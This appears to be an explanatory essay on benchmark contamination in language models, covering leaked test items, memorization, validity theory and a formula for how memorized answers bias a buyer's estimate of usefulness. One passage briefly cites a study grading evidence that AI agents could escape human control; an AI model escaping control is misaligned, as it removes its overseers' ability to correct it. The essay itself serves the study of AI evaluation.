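# Intended use of a benchmark score and whether memorized answers invalidate it

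## Benchmark scores, leaked answers and what validity means

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare or judge AI models. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available, often with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. A contaminated model may give some correct answers only because they were in its training data. These are memorized answers, and the amount they add to the score is inflation.

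The harm done by an inflated score depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Suppose a model gets 80% on a public coding test, partly by repeating memorized answers, and nobody knows how large that part is. A buyer at a software firm uses the score to predict how much of the firm's routine work the model will get right. A researcher who tracks progress compares it with last year's 65% and concludes that models have become better at solving programming problems. A safety reviewer wants to know whether the model's code will be free of security holes when nobody checks it. An official has to judge whether the model is dangerous, for instance because it could help someone break into computer networks, and takes some comfort from the 20% it failed. Inflation of 15 points would mislead these four people by different amounts, and would mislead the official in a different direction.

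### How test items reach training data

Benchmark items get into training data most directly by copying. A benchmark's makers publish it so that others can use it, users repost the items in code repositories and on forums, and the programs that gather web text for training collect all of this. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, note that many developers have found benchmark questions in their own training data. Near copies are harder to keep out, because a filter that looks for matching strings of words will miss a reworded problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search of the training text of Olmo 3, an open model, that found problems with the same meaning for 78% of a set of CodeForces programming problems and exact duplicates for half of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

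Outsiders usually cannot search the training text, so they look for signs of leaked test items in what the model writes. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave a test question to each of four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and then wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, including a typing error in the original ("examble"). The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question and the reference answer both matched in full. By that rule, ERNIE had leaked 96% of HumanEval, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

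There are also signs of leakage during the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to carry out tasks. The same researchers ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 9 of them, its output included grading rules that were in neither its instructions nor the files it had opened. The same happened on one task with its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are weaker evidence than the word-for-word recitations.

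### Exposure, memorization and inflation

A model trained on a test item has not necessarily memorized it. To test this, Bordt and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text, some 4 times and others up to 144 times, while holding out 10,000 questions. The difference in accuracy between inserted and held-out questions measures how much seeing the questions in training inflated the score.

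The gap was wider in larger models. After training on 7 billion tokens (word fragments), four repetitions produced a gap of 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. The gap narrowed with more training text, because the model forgets earlier examples. The "Chinchilla" rule of thumb sets the amount of training text at about 20 tokens per parameter. In the smallest model, twelve repetitions gave an 18-point gap at twice the Chinchilla amount and no measurable gap at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount. In a further test on OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four repetitions raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and modest further training on other text removed 87% of the gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect grows with repetition and that models forget.

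Since developers now train most models on far more text than the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues think that many large models have forgotten what they saw early in training. They infer this from those models' training settings, not from tests of the models' answers. The inference also provides little evidence about questions that recur throughout training, which the models in these experiments retained best. Questions from a popular benchmark are likely to recur.

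So leakage mattered a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others. To explain this, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Contamination Paradox* that how much a model memorizes a test set depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its "incentive" (how much memorizing the test would reduce its overall training error). The incentive depends on the dose, which is the test's share of the training tokens. A hundred copies of a test are a large dose in a small training set but a tiny one among trillions of tokens. Still, Bordt and colleagues estimate that even a single insertion of 10,000 questions, about 0.003% of the training tokens of a mid-sized model trained at the Chinchilla amount, could add as much as 3 points.

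Scores need not rise gradually with the number of leaked copies either. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition problems that requires written-out solutions. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100.

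The fraction of a test's items that were in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much the score is inflated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. But 80% of the items had leaked, so the most it could have scored was 20%. ERNIE was right on about 86% of the items it did not recite. If those items are a fair sample of what the model can do unaided, the inflation is only about 5 points. The inflation could be much larger if ERNIE had memorized those items too, without happening to recite them in full, and the published numbers are not enough to tell whether it had.

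### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Educational and psychological testers have long dealt with test takers who have already seen the material, and they have precise terms for the problem. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this definition, a benchmark can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a mathematics test may be valid for placing pupils in next year's course but not for judging their teachers.

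Older textbooks divided validity into separate types. A test had content validity if its items covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores predicted some outcome of interest, and construct validity if they reflected an underlying ability, or construct, that nobody can observe directly. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that these are all evidence for one judgement about whether the meaning people attach to a score, and what they do because of it, is justified. That judgement, he argued, includes the consequences of using the test.

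Messick also described the fault that contamination produces, which he called construct-irrelevant easiness. It occurs when some test takers already know the material, as when a musician in a sight-reading examination gets a piece that he or she has practised for years. The musician plays correctly, but the mark is too high because it is meant to measure sight-reading. Messick held that such irrelevant influences are always a source of invalidity for a claim about the construct, but he made an allowance for pure prediction. Heavy reading demands spoil a test of subject knowledge, but they become relevant if the tester only wants to predict performance in a job that itself requires reading. The buyer's position is roughly the same, with memory in place of reading. A memorized answer is no evidence of the model's skill, but it may still help to predict the model's output if the firm's tasks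 call for the same answer.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the unified view combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is defensible. This objection makes less difference for contaminated benchmarks than one might expect. Someone who follows Cizek would say that memorized answers damage the score's meaning and that each use then needs its own defence, so the buyer and the researcher would still differ as much as before.

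Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, supplies the working method. Whoever relies on a score first writes down the interpretation and use as an argument, a chain of inferences that runs from the answers to the decision, and then checks whether each inference is plausible. Kane discusses four kinds of inference. For the coding test, with 500 items for the sake of illustration, they look like this:

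| Inference | The step for the 80% score | Effect of memorized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The code passes the checks on 400 of 500 items, so the score is 80% | None; the answers are correct |
| Generalization | The model would get about 80% on other items of the same kind | Breaks, since the model has no stored answers to the other items |
| Extrapolation | Success on such items goes with success in programming work outside the test | Carries the error forward, unless the work repeats the memorized items |
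| Decision | The expected success justifies buying, publishing, releasing or restricting the model | Depends on who bears the cost of the error |

The step most likely to fail is generalization, which goes from the score to the claim. It clearly failed in the MATH experiment. When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than models that had never seen the test. A large model's score might not fall so far, because it would have some ability of its own. The models in the experiment had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without contamination, so nearly all their correct answers came from memory.

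If the training data contained the answers to most of the firm's tasks, the buyer can use a score on memorized test items to predict performance on memorized work, without assuming anything about new problems. But the buyer then needs evidence beyond the 80% score that the firm's tasks do repeat in this way.

### From examinations to AI models

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, had already applied Messick's view to the measures researchers use to grade machine-written text. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, extend the approach to AI evaluation in general. They start from the claim and ask whether it concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain linear algebra textbook, or a construct such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask how far the claim is from what the benchmark measured, since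 a wider gap requires more evidence. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider three claims that people might base on a good GPQA score. The narrowest is that the model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind, and for that it is mostly enough to show that the questions cover the field and that the result holds in other settings. The second, that the model can answer scientific questions in general, also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict success on other science questions, and they found no such evidence in the original GPQA paper. The broadest, that the model has general reasoning ability,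 requires all of this and construct validity. They raise memorization in connection with this last claim, writing that it is unclear whether GPQA measures scientific reasoning or only specialized knowledge and memorization.

That seems too late. Their scheme treats accuracy on GPQA and accuracy on new GPQA questions as the same property, so the narrowest claim needs little evidence beyond the measurement. But leaked answers can raise a model's accuracy on GPQA without raising its accuracy on new questions. ERNIE could recite about 35% of the main GPQA set with its answers, and for such a model even a claim about new multiple-choice questions needs separate evidence. The framework can easily treat this as a failure to generalize beyond the test conditions, but a reader who looked for memorization only under "reasoning" would miss it.

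Safety researchers have begun to use the approach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses three of the framework's five forms of validity to grade studies of whether AI agents could escape human control. A claim counts as speculative if the evidence for it is insufficient on any of the three.

### A score that guides and a score that certifies

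In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, who also co-wrote *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguishes a benchmark that guides development from one that certifies readiness, a distinction that cuts across the four readers. A team building a model needs to know whether each version is better than the last, so it can tolerate a score that is 15 points too high as long as the better version still scores higher. Someone deciding whether a system is fit for release needs the level itself to be meaningful. The consequences of error also differ. A development team that misreads its benchmark loses some training time, but when an unready system passes a certifying test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A firm can at least run a pilot before committing to a system, but regulators often can't.

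Koyejo draws on image recognition for evidence that improvements on a benchmark can carry over to new data even when the absolute scores do not. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the benchmark on which the field had competed for almost a decade, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, and the best model on the original test dropped from 83% to 72%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

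This result is less reassuring about contaminated benchmarks than it seems. Recht and colleagues did not find that the models had overfitted to the old test. If they had, the later models, which followed more years of tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less. Accuracy more likely fell because the new images were a little harder, since it returned almost exactly to its original level when the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images. A harder test lowers every model's score by a similar amount and preserves the ranking, whereas leaked answers raise the scores of the models that saw them and can change it. Koyejo says in a note that the ImageNet result does not extend to contamination.

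Studies disagree on whether leaks change rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds that they rarely do. It compares a model's accuracy on original and paraphrased items, a method that flagged only 62% to 86% of deliberately contaminated models in trials. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, however, ERNIE drops from first to last of four models when leaked items earn no credit, as its average falls from 85% to 69%. That reversal depends on the harsh assumption that ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked items by itself, and the GSM8K figures give some reason to doubt that assumption. Together, the two papers suggest that rankings are safe when leakage is light or even across models, but that a single heavily contaminated model can rank higher than it should.

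On the testers' definition of validity, somebody has to say what a benchmark score was for before leaked answers can justify discarding the benchmark. Some would discard it regardless, which is roughly what happened when the coding test SWE-bench Verified was retired. The buyer's claim is that the model is useful, and that depends on how often real tasks repeat what was in the training data. The researcher's claim is about novel generalization, which means success on problems whose answers and close equivalents were absent from training. The safety reviewer needs to know how the model behaves when it is not taking a familiar test. The official's claim is that the model's ability to do something dangerous does not exceed a certain level, and for that claim a score that is too high is a different kind of mistake from one that is too low.

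## When a memorized answer predicts usefulness

The buyer in the coding example wants to know how much of the firm's work the model will get right. For that purpose there is a good case for letting memorized answers count:

1. The buyer uses the score to predict success on deployment tasks, meaning the tasks people actually give the model, weighted by how often they give them.
2. The answers to some of those tasks, or near copies of them, were in the training data.
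3. When one of those tasks comes up at work, the model recalls the answer as it did in the test.
4. So recall is part of the model's usefulness, and a score that is meant to predict usefulness should reflect it.

The first premise is a choice about what the score is for, and the researcher who tracks progress would reject it. The second and third are factual claims that could be true of one firm and false of another. Even if all three hold, they don't show that the contaminated score is correct, since the test may contain many more memorized answers than the work does.

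Some jobs depend on recall. *Memory Dial* (2026), which presents a way to make models memorize more or less of their training data, gives the example of legal assistants that have to reproduce standard clauses exactly. Another example is a system for a religious community that wants its sacred texts word for word. In either job, a paraphrase would be an error.

The argument may also apply to current models on a much larger scale. Developers can try to cover every common task in training, so that users seldom ask for anything unfamiliar. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* raises a "fundamental objection" to its own approach, that perhaps language models are useful even if they mostly handle problems close to ones they have seen. The paper accepts the objection but replies that anyone who takes this route should say openly that the usual separation between training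 and test data no longer holds. It adds that a model that is very good at interpolating between known examples may still not be equivalent, in practice, to one that can handle unfamiliar problems. The first reply concerns disclosure and does not affect the buyer's prediction. The second matters to the buyer only to the extent that the firm's work includes unfamiliar problems.

### What data will the tool meet?

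*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) contains an early statement of the underlying principle. Researchers in this field trained models on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and commonly split the files at random into training and test sets. Because programmers copy files from one another, near copies of many test files ended up in the training set. Allamanis checked ten public datasets whose creators had already tried to remove copies, and found that between 5% and 69% of the entries were still duplicates.

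He told researchers to decide whether to remove duplicates by asking what data the finished tool will have to work on. A code completion tool, for example, suggests the next word or symbol as a programmer types. Programmers who want to reuse existing code paste it instead of typing it out, so the tool rarely has to complete code that already exists elsewhere, and duplicates should not count in its test. A deobfuscation tool restores readable names to code in which someone has replaced them with meaningless ones. If that code contains many copied libraries, recognizing a known library is a valid way to restore its names, so the test should include duplicates.

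For his experiments, Allamanis assumed that the tools would meet no duplicates in use. He trained each model on data with duplicates, then measured its accuracy with and without the test files that had near copies in the training set. These are some of his results for a collection of JavaScript code:

| Task and model | Accuracy without near copies | Accuracy with near copies |
|---|---|---|
| Next word or symbol, simple neural model | 49.1% | 55.1% |
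| Next word, names only, same model | 8.6% | 17.7% |
| Text strings in code, PHOG | 25.6% | 43.9% |
| Names of variables, JsNice | 34.4% | 55.0% |

Near copies doubled the simple model's accuracy on names. Many names are rare and so hard to predict, unless the model has seen them in the same place in a nearly identical file. The gap widened as Allamanis gave the simple model more capacity, so near copies can also favour a larger model in a comparison.

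The last row is less clear-cut. Allamanis scored JsNice as if people would give it only new code. Its developers told him that the code people submitted to their public service often included parts of common libraries, in various versions. He agreed that for this use both the training and test data should contain duplicates. For those users, 34.4% is probably too low. But 55.0% may not be right either, because the share of duplicated code in a collection from GitHub may differ from the share in what people submit.

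Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, state the same principle for scientific claims in general. They regard dependence between training and test samples as a fault unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. In one of their examples, researchers trained and tested a model on tissue images from the same patients, then claimed that it could predict gene mutations in new patients. A claim about further images from the original patients would have been better supported. Such claims can be worth making, for example in drug repurposing, where chemists look for new uses of existing drugs. The samples a model has to judge there can come from the same pool as its training data, as *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* points out.

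In web search, training on near duplicates of test queries can distort research comparisons but help a working search engine. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, found that 69% of the topics in Robust04, a standard test of search systems, had near duplicates in two large collections of training queries. They trained five ranking models with and without such queries. The effects were mostly small but sometimes changed which system scored higher, so the researchers advise keeping near duplicates out of academic experiments. They thought the effect might be "highly desirable" in a working search engine, presuming that people submit the same queries again.

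### The size of the error

Allamanis's principle is to match the test to the use, and a little algebra gives the cost of a mismatch. Suppose that a model's accuracy is *a* on items it did not see in training and *a + g* on items it did see, so that *g* is the gain from exposure. Let the contaminated share, *c*, be the fraction of test items whose answer, or a near copy of it, was in the training data. Then:

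score = (1 − c)a + c(a + g) = a + cg

The recurrence share, *r*, is the same fraction for deployment tasks. People at work word their requests in their own way, however, and a model may fail to recall an answer when the wording changes. Let *k* be the fraction of the gain that survives real wording. It may well be below 1: *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on law questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to things indirectly. If usefulness is the model's success rate on deployment tasks, then:

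usefulness = (1 − r)a + r(a + kg) = a + rkg

Subtracting the second result from the first gives the buyer's error:

score − usefulness = g(c − rk)

Contamination inflates the score by *cg*, but the buyer's error is smaller if recall also helps the model do the work, which offsets some of the inflation. The score is exactly right when *c* equals *rk*, too high when *c* is larger, and too low when *c* is smaller. The error is proportional to *g*, so a large contaminated share does little harm if exposure barely helps, which is roughly what Fröbe and colleagues found.

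### A worked example

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) provides figures we can use to quantify this. One of the datasets it examines is Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, split at random into a training set and a test set. No question appears twice in identical words, but annotators who checked 1,000 test questions found that 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from a training question by only a word or two. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

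One of the systems they examined was T5-11B+SSM, a language model from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). It does "closed-book" question answering, which means it relies on what its parameters store instead of consulting documents. It answered 36.6% of all the test questions correctly, and 77.2% of the repeated ones.

With *c* at 0.325, the repeated questions account for about 25 of the 36.6 points (0.325 × 77.2). The other 11.5 points came from the remaining 67.5% of the questions, so *a* is about 17% and *g* is about 60 points. The table applies the formula to several kinds of user. These calculations are approximate, and Lewis and colleagues did not make them.

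| r | k | Usefulness | Error of the 36.6% score | Error of a clean score of 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 47% | 11 points too low | 30 points too low |
| 0.325 | 1 | 36.6% | None | 20 points too low |
| 0.10 | 1 | 23% | 14 points too high | 6 points too low |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 20% | 17 points too high | 3 points too low |
| 0 | Any | 17% | 20 points too high | None |

Lewis and colleagues also give figures that can be used to check the estimate of *a*. On questions that were not repeats, the model's accuracy was 22.2% where the training set contained the same answer to some other question, and 9.4% where it did not contain the answer at all. The average of these, weighted by group size, puts *a* at about 15%. This probably differs from the first estimate because the annotators covered only 1,000 of the 3,610 test questions, while the score of 36.6% covers them all. The true value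 could be a little lower than either estimate, since the model had some extra training questions that the annotators did not check for repeats.

For people who ask Google this kind of question, *r* could be close to 0.325, because the training and test questions came from the same stream of queries. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) kept only queries of eight or more words that several users had issued within a short period, which favours recurring questions and so tends to make *r* higher in the dataset than in real use. The dataset also has no exact repeats, which tends to make *r* lower, since real users do type the same query twice. If a company put the same model on an internal help desk, *r* could be near zero, and the success rate would then be less than half the published score.

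The better choice of model can depend on the recurrence share. DPR, a system that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, scored 41.3% overall and 69.4% on the repeated questions, so its *a* is about 28%. It is better than T5 on new questions and worse on repeated ones. If *k* is 1 for both models, DPR is the better choice until repeats make up about 58% of a user's questions, and T5 is better beyond that.

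### A clean test can be too pessimistic

On a test with no contaminated items, *c* is zero, so the score is *a* and the error is −*rkg*. Even a clean test therefore understates the model's usefulness to the buyer whenever some of the work recurs and the model can still recall the answers.

The clean score is still closer to the truth than the contaminated one when *rk* is less than half of *c*, which in the example means *r* is below about 0.16. When *r* is 0.10, the clean score is 6 points too low and the contaminated one is 14 points too high. A buyer who knows nothing about *r* can't tell which score to prefer.

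Scientists who make environmental maps have argued over much the same problem. They measure something such as forest biomass at a limited number of places, train a model to fill in the rest of the map, and then estimate the map's accuracy. If the measured places lie in clusters and the scientists pick test points at random, most test points will be close to a training point and the map will look more accurate than it is. Many therefore keep the test points away from the training points. In one study of central African forests, the share of variation that the model explained ranged from 14% to 53%, depending on the method of evaluation.

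Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, compared the methods on a simulated map of biomass in part of the Amazon basin, for which they knew the true values. When the training points were spread at random, forcing the test points away from them made the map look much less accurate than it was. They recommend choosing test points whose distances from the training points resemble those of the locations the model will predict across the whole map. This gave reliable estimates except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, where the estimates were too optimistic.

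The equivalent for a language model would be a test that repeats the training data as often as the user's own tasks do, in the wording users would choose. No single test can do this for every buyer, because *r* differs between buyers. Testers could instead publish separate accuracies for seen and unseen items, as Lewis and colleagues did, and let each buyer weight them. But while mapmakers know where their training points are, buyers of a commercial model usually have no access to the training data, so they can't easily tell which of their own tasks are close to it.

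### What the formula assumes

The formula attributes the whole gap between seen and unseen items to exposure, which assumes that they are equally difficult. That is unlikely. *Soft Contamination* found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in Olmo 3's training text, and questions that many people ask are probably easier too. Some of T5's 60-point gap may therefore come from easier questions rather than memory. This makes no difference to the buyer if *k* is 1 and the recurring tasks at work are easier to the same degree. It makes some difference if *k* is below 1, because new wording weakens recall but doesn't make an easy question hard. For example, if 20 of the 60 points came from easier questions, usefulness with *r* at 0.10 and *k* at 0.5 would be about 21% instead of 20%.

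A more serious problem is the assumption that training on some of the test items leaves accuracy on the others unchanged. In one experiment in *Soft Contamination*, researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on that half, and to 87% on the half left out of training. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence because the model started barely above chance there. An estimate of *g* based on the gap between the two halves would have been close to zero, even though the training raised the whole score by more than 20 points.

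This complicates the finding that scores on clean tests are too low. The unseen half of MuSR looks like a clean test, but a buyer whose tasks don't resemble MuSR might see none of the 20-point gain. For that buyer, even the "clean" score would be too high. Gains do sometimes extend to other benchmarks. Training on equivalents of problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, and a firm that needs short Python functions would presumably benefit.

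Memorized answers can also go out of date. A benchmark's answer key stays fixed, but the right answer to the Natural Questions item "who ran the fastest 40 yard dash in the nfl" changes whenever someone breaks the record. For such questions, *k* could even be negative if the memorized answer keeps the model from giving the new one. Exposure can also lower scores on the test itself. On Robust04, which uses documents from 1989 to 1996, near duplicates from the much newer training collections made two of the five search models significantly worse on the main measure. Fröbe and colleagues suggest the age difference as a possible explanation.

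*c* has to be measured in the same units as the score. In the JavaScript collection, about 24% of the test files should have had near copies in the training set. If those files had held 24% of the variables, and JsNice had named all of those correctly and 34.4% of the rest, its accuracy would have been about 50%. Its actual accuracy was 55%, so the duplicated files must have held a larger share of the variables than of the files.

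The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, so it doesn't apply when attackers choose inputs to make a model fail. It also values every success equally, though a buyer may not want to pay much for successes that come from recall. Lewis and colleagues built a simple program that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. It got 26.7% of Natural Questions right, slightly more than BART, a language model tested closed-book, but it got none right when the answer was not in the training set. If a firm's tasks recur often enough to justify relying on a contaminated score, a searchable file of old answers might handle many of them for less money.

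## Whether real tasks repeat what is in the training data

Memorized answers help the buyer only if some of the firm's tasks have answers in the training data (a high *r*) and the model still recalls those answers when people use their own wording (a high *k*). Researchers have published a fair amount of evidence on both, but little of it measures *r* or *k* directly.

### How often people repeat each other's requests

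Repetition is easiest to measure by counting how often a request appears more than once in the same log. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt and vote on the replies of two anonymous models. Between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates eliminated 20% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in the month with the highest share of duplicates. Fewer requests carried over from one month to the next. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near duplicates. Arena visitors lean towards software developers, and they come to compare models, so stock puzzles such as counting the r's in "strawberry" are probably more common there than elsewhere.

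WildChat is closer to ordinary use. It is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. In *InstCache*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied whether a chatbot company could save computing time by storing and reusing answers. They used a version of WildChat with about a million conversations and removed requests such as "hello" and "test" that drew very short replies, along with identical requests from the same internet address. Only 3.7% of the remaining opening requests were repeats. They contrast this with web search, where most queries have fewer than five words and repeats are common enough for search engines to store results.

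Other papers have found far more repetition in WildChat. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 1.02 million English conversations from WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, and removed those that shared frequently repeated seven-word sequences. This left 248,000, so about three-quarters of the conversations were repetitive by that measure. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in 81,196 WildChat conversations.

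Much of this repetition comes from software. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces the surges late in WildChat-4.8M to automated use, in which many prompts had identical templates for jobs such as translation. The instruction in these prompts stays the same, but the text to translate is usually new, and so is the correct answer. Counting repeated wording therefore overstates how often tasks recur for a buyer's purposes.

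People also repeat their own queries. For *MeanCache* (2024), 20 ChatGPT users ran a script on their own histories, which held about 27,000 queries in all. On average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled an earlier one. But a close resemblance doesn't mean that two queries make the same request. When Zou and colleagues checked a system that matches requests by meaning, about 30% of its matches were wrong even with a strict threshold. For example, it could match "how to create blog post" with "how can you help me on creating my blog site".

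Exact counts have the opposite fault, because they miss requests that are predictable but have not occurred before. Zou and colleagues trained a small language model on past requests and had it generate the requests it rated most likely. They tried this on short opening requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, after removing all identical requests. The model's guesses still matched 20% of the held-out requests word for word.

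### From repeated requests to answers in the training data

*r* depends on whether the training data contained the answer, so none of these figures estimates it. Thousands of people may ask who won a match played after the model's training ended. Their requests repeat each other, but the answer is not in the training data. Someone else may describe a loaf of bread that failed to rise in words nobody has used before, even though many web pages explain the problem. For WildChat's users, *r* could therefore be far above 3.7% and far below three-quarters.

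The nearest thing to a measurement of *r* is based on models' replies. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave everyday writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Because the training data is undisclosed, they searched 10 terabytes of web text instead for passages of at least 50 characters that exactly matched the replies. Such passages made up about 7% to 15% of the replies' text, depending on the model. Rates were similar in 58,164 real conversations from WildChat and 14,675 from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

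Explanatory writing overlapped with the web 3 to 10 times as much as creative writing, and the average for encyclopedia articles was over 27%. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Aerni and colleagues also asked the models to write news articles about real events, some from before the models' training ended and some from after. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that about half of the overlap for those events was stock phrasing that a model would produce without having been trained on text about them.

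This overlap could overestimate or underestimate *r*. A match of 50 characters may be only a common phrase, and the search can miss a fact that a model takes from its training data and states in new words. The overlap is also a share of the text, while *r* is a share of the tasks. The comparison between tasks is more informative than the level of overlap. Explaining what is already known draws much more on existing text than making something up does.

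Training data can also help with requests that it doesn't contain. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on data in which Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. They compared each version's replies to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B, using another model as judge. The 0% version won 23.5% of the comparisons and the 70% version won 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Fewer than a tenth of Arena prompts recur from one month to the next, so recall of specific answers probably explains little of this gain. More likely, the model learned what kind of reply suits such prompts. This would benefit a buyer whose staff ask similar things, but *r* doesn't include that benefit.

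### When the wording changes

Recall can survive small changes of wording, as T5's did on the repeated questions in Lewis and colleagues' study. The 19.8-point fall on law questions in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* came from a more drastic change. The researchers took 100 MMLU questions, about 17 from each of six subjects, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The paraphrase used entirely different words. The indirect version described the people or things in the question by some property or event instead of naming them. Six models answered all three versions:

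| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Scores fell by an average of 7 points from the original to the indirect version. The drop ranged from 2 points in history to 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

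These numbers are not very reliable. With about 17 law questions, a fall of 19.8 points is only three or four questions per model on average. The paper also gives two different averages for accuracy on the original questions, 61.5% across models and 66.0% across subjects, although both should describe the same answers. If the lower one is right, the falls by subject are too large by 4 or 5 points on average. DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is hardly better than guessing among four options, and a fault in collecting its answers is a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o was the only model that did not lose accuracy on the indirect version, but it had also written the new questions.

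The researchers attribute the falls to memorized wording, but indirect reference also makes a question harder, because the model first has to work out what the question is about. They could have checked for this by rewriting some unpublished questions in the same way and seeing whether accuracy fell as far when there was nothing to recall. Instead, they argue that the largest falls came in the subjects with the most exposure on the web. That match is loose, partly because some of the exposure figures they cite for law and ethics belong to neighbouring subjects such as accounting and philosophy. Also, science and technology had the highest exposure of any category in their web search, but accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5 points.

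Even if memorization explained the whole fall, the study would not give a value for *k*, because it did not measure how much the models had gained from exposure. The result does little more than make it plausible that *k* is below 1 for some models on some subjects.

Newer models also give inconsistent answers to different versions of a question, even when they have no leaked answer to recall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 new questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to get every version in a group right on repeated tries.

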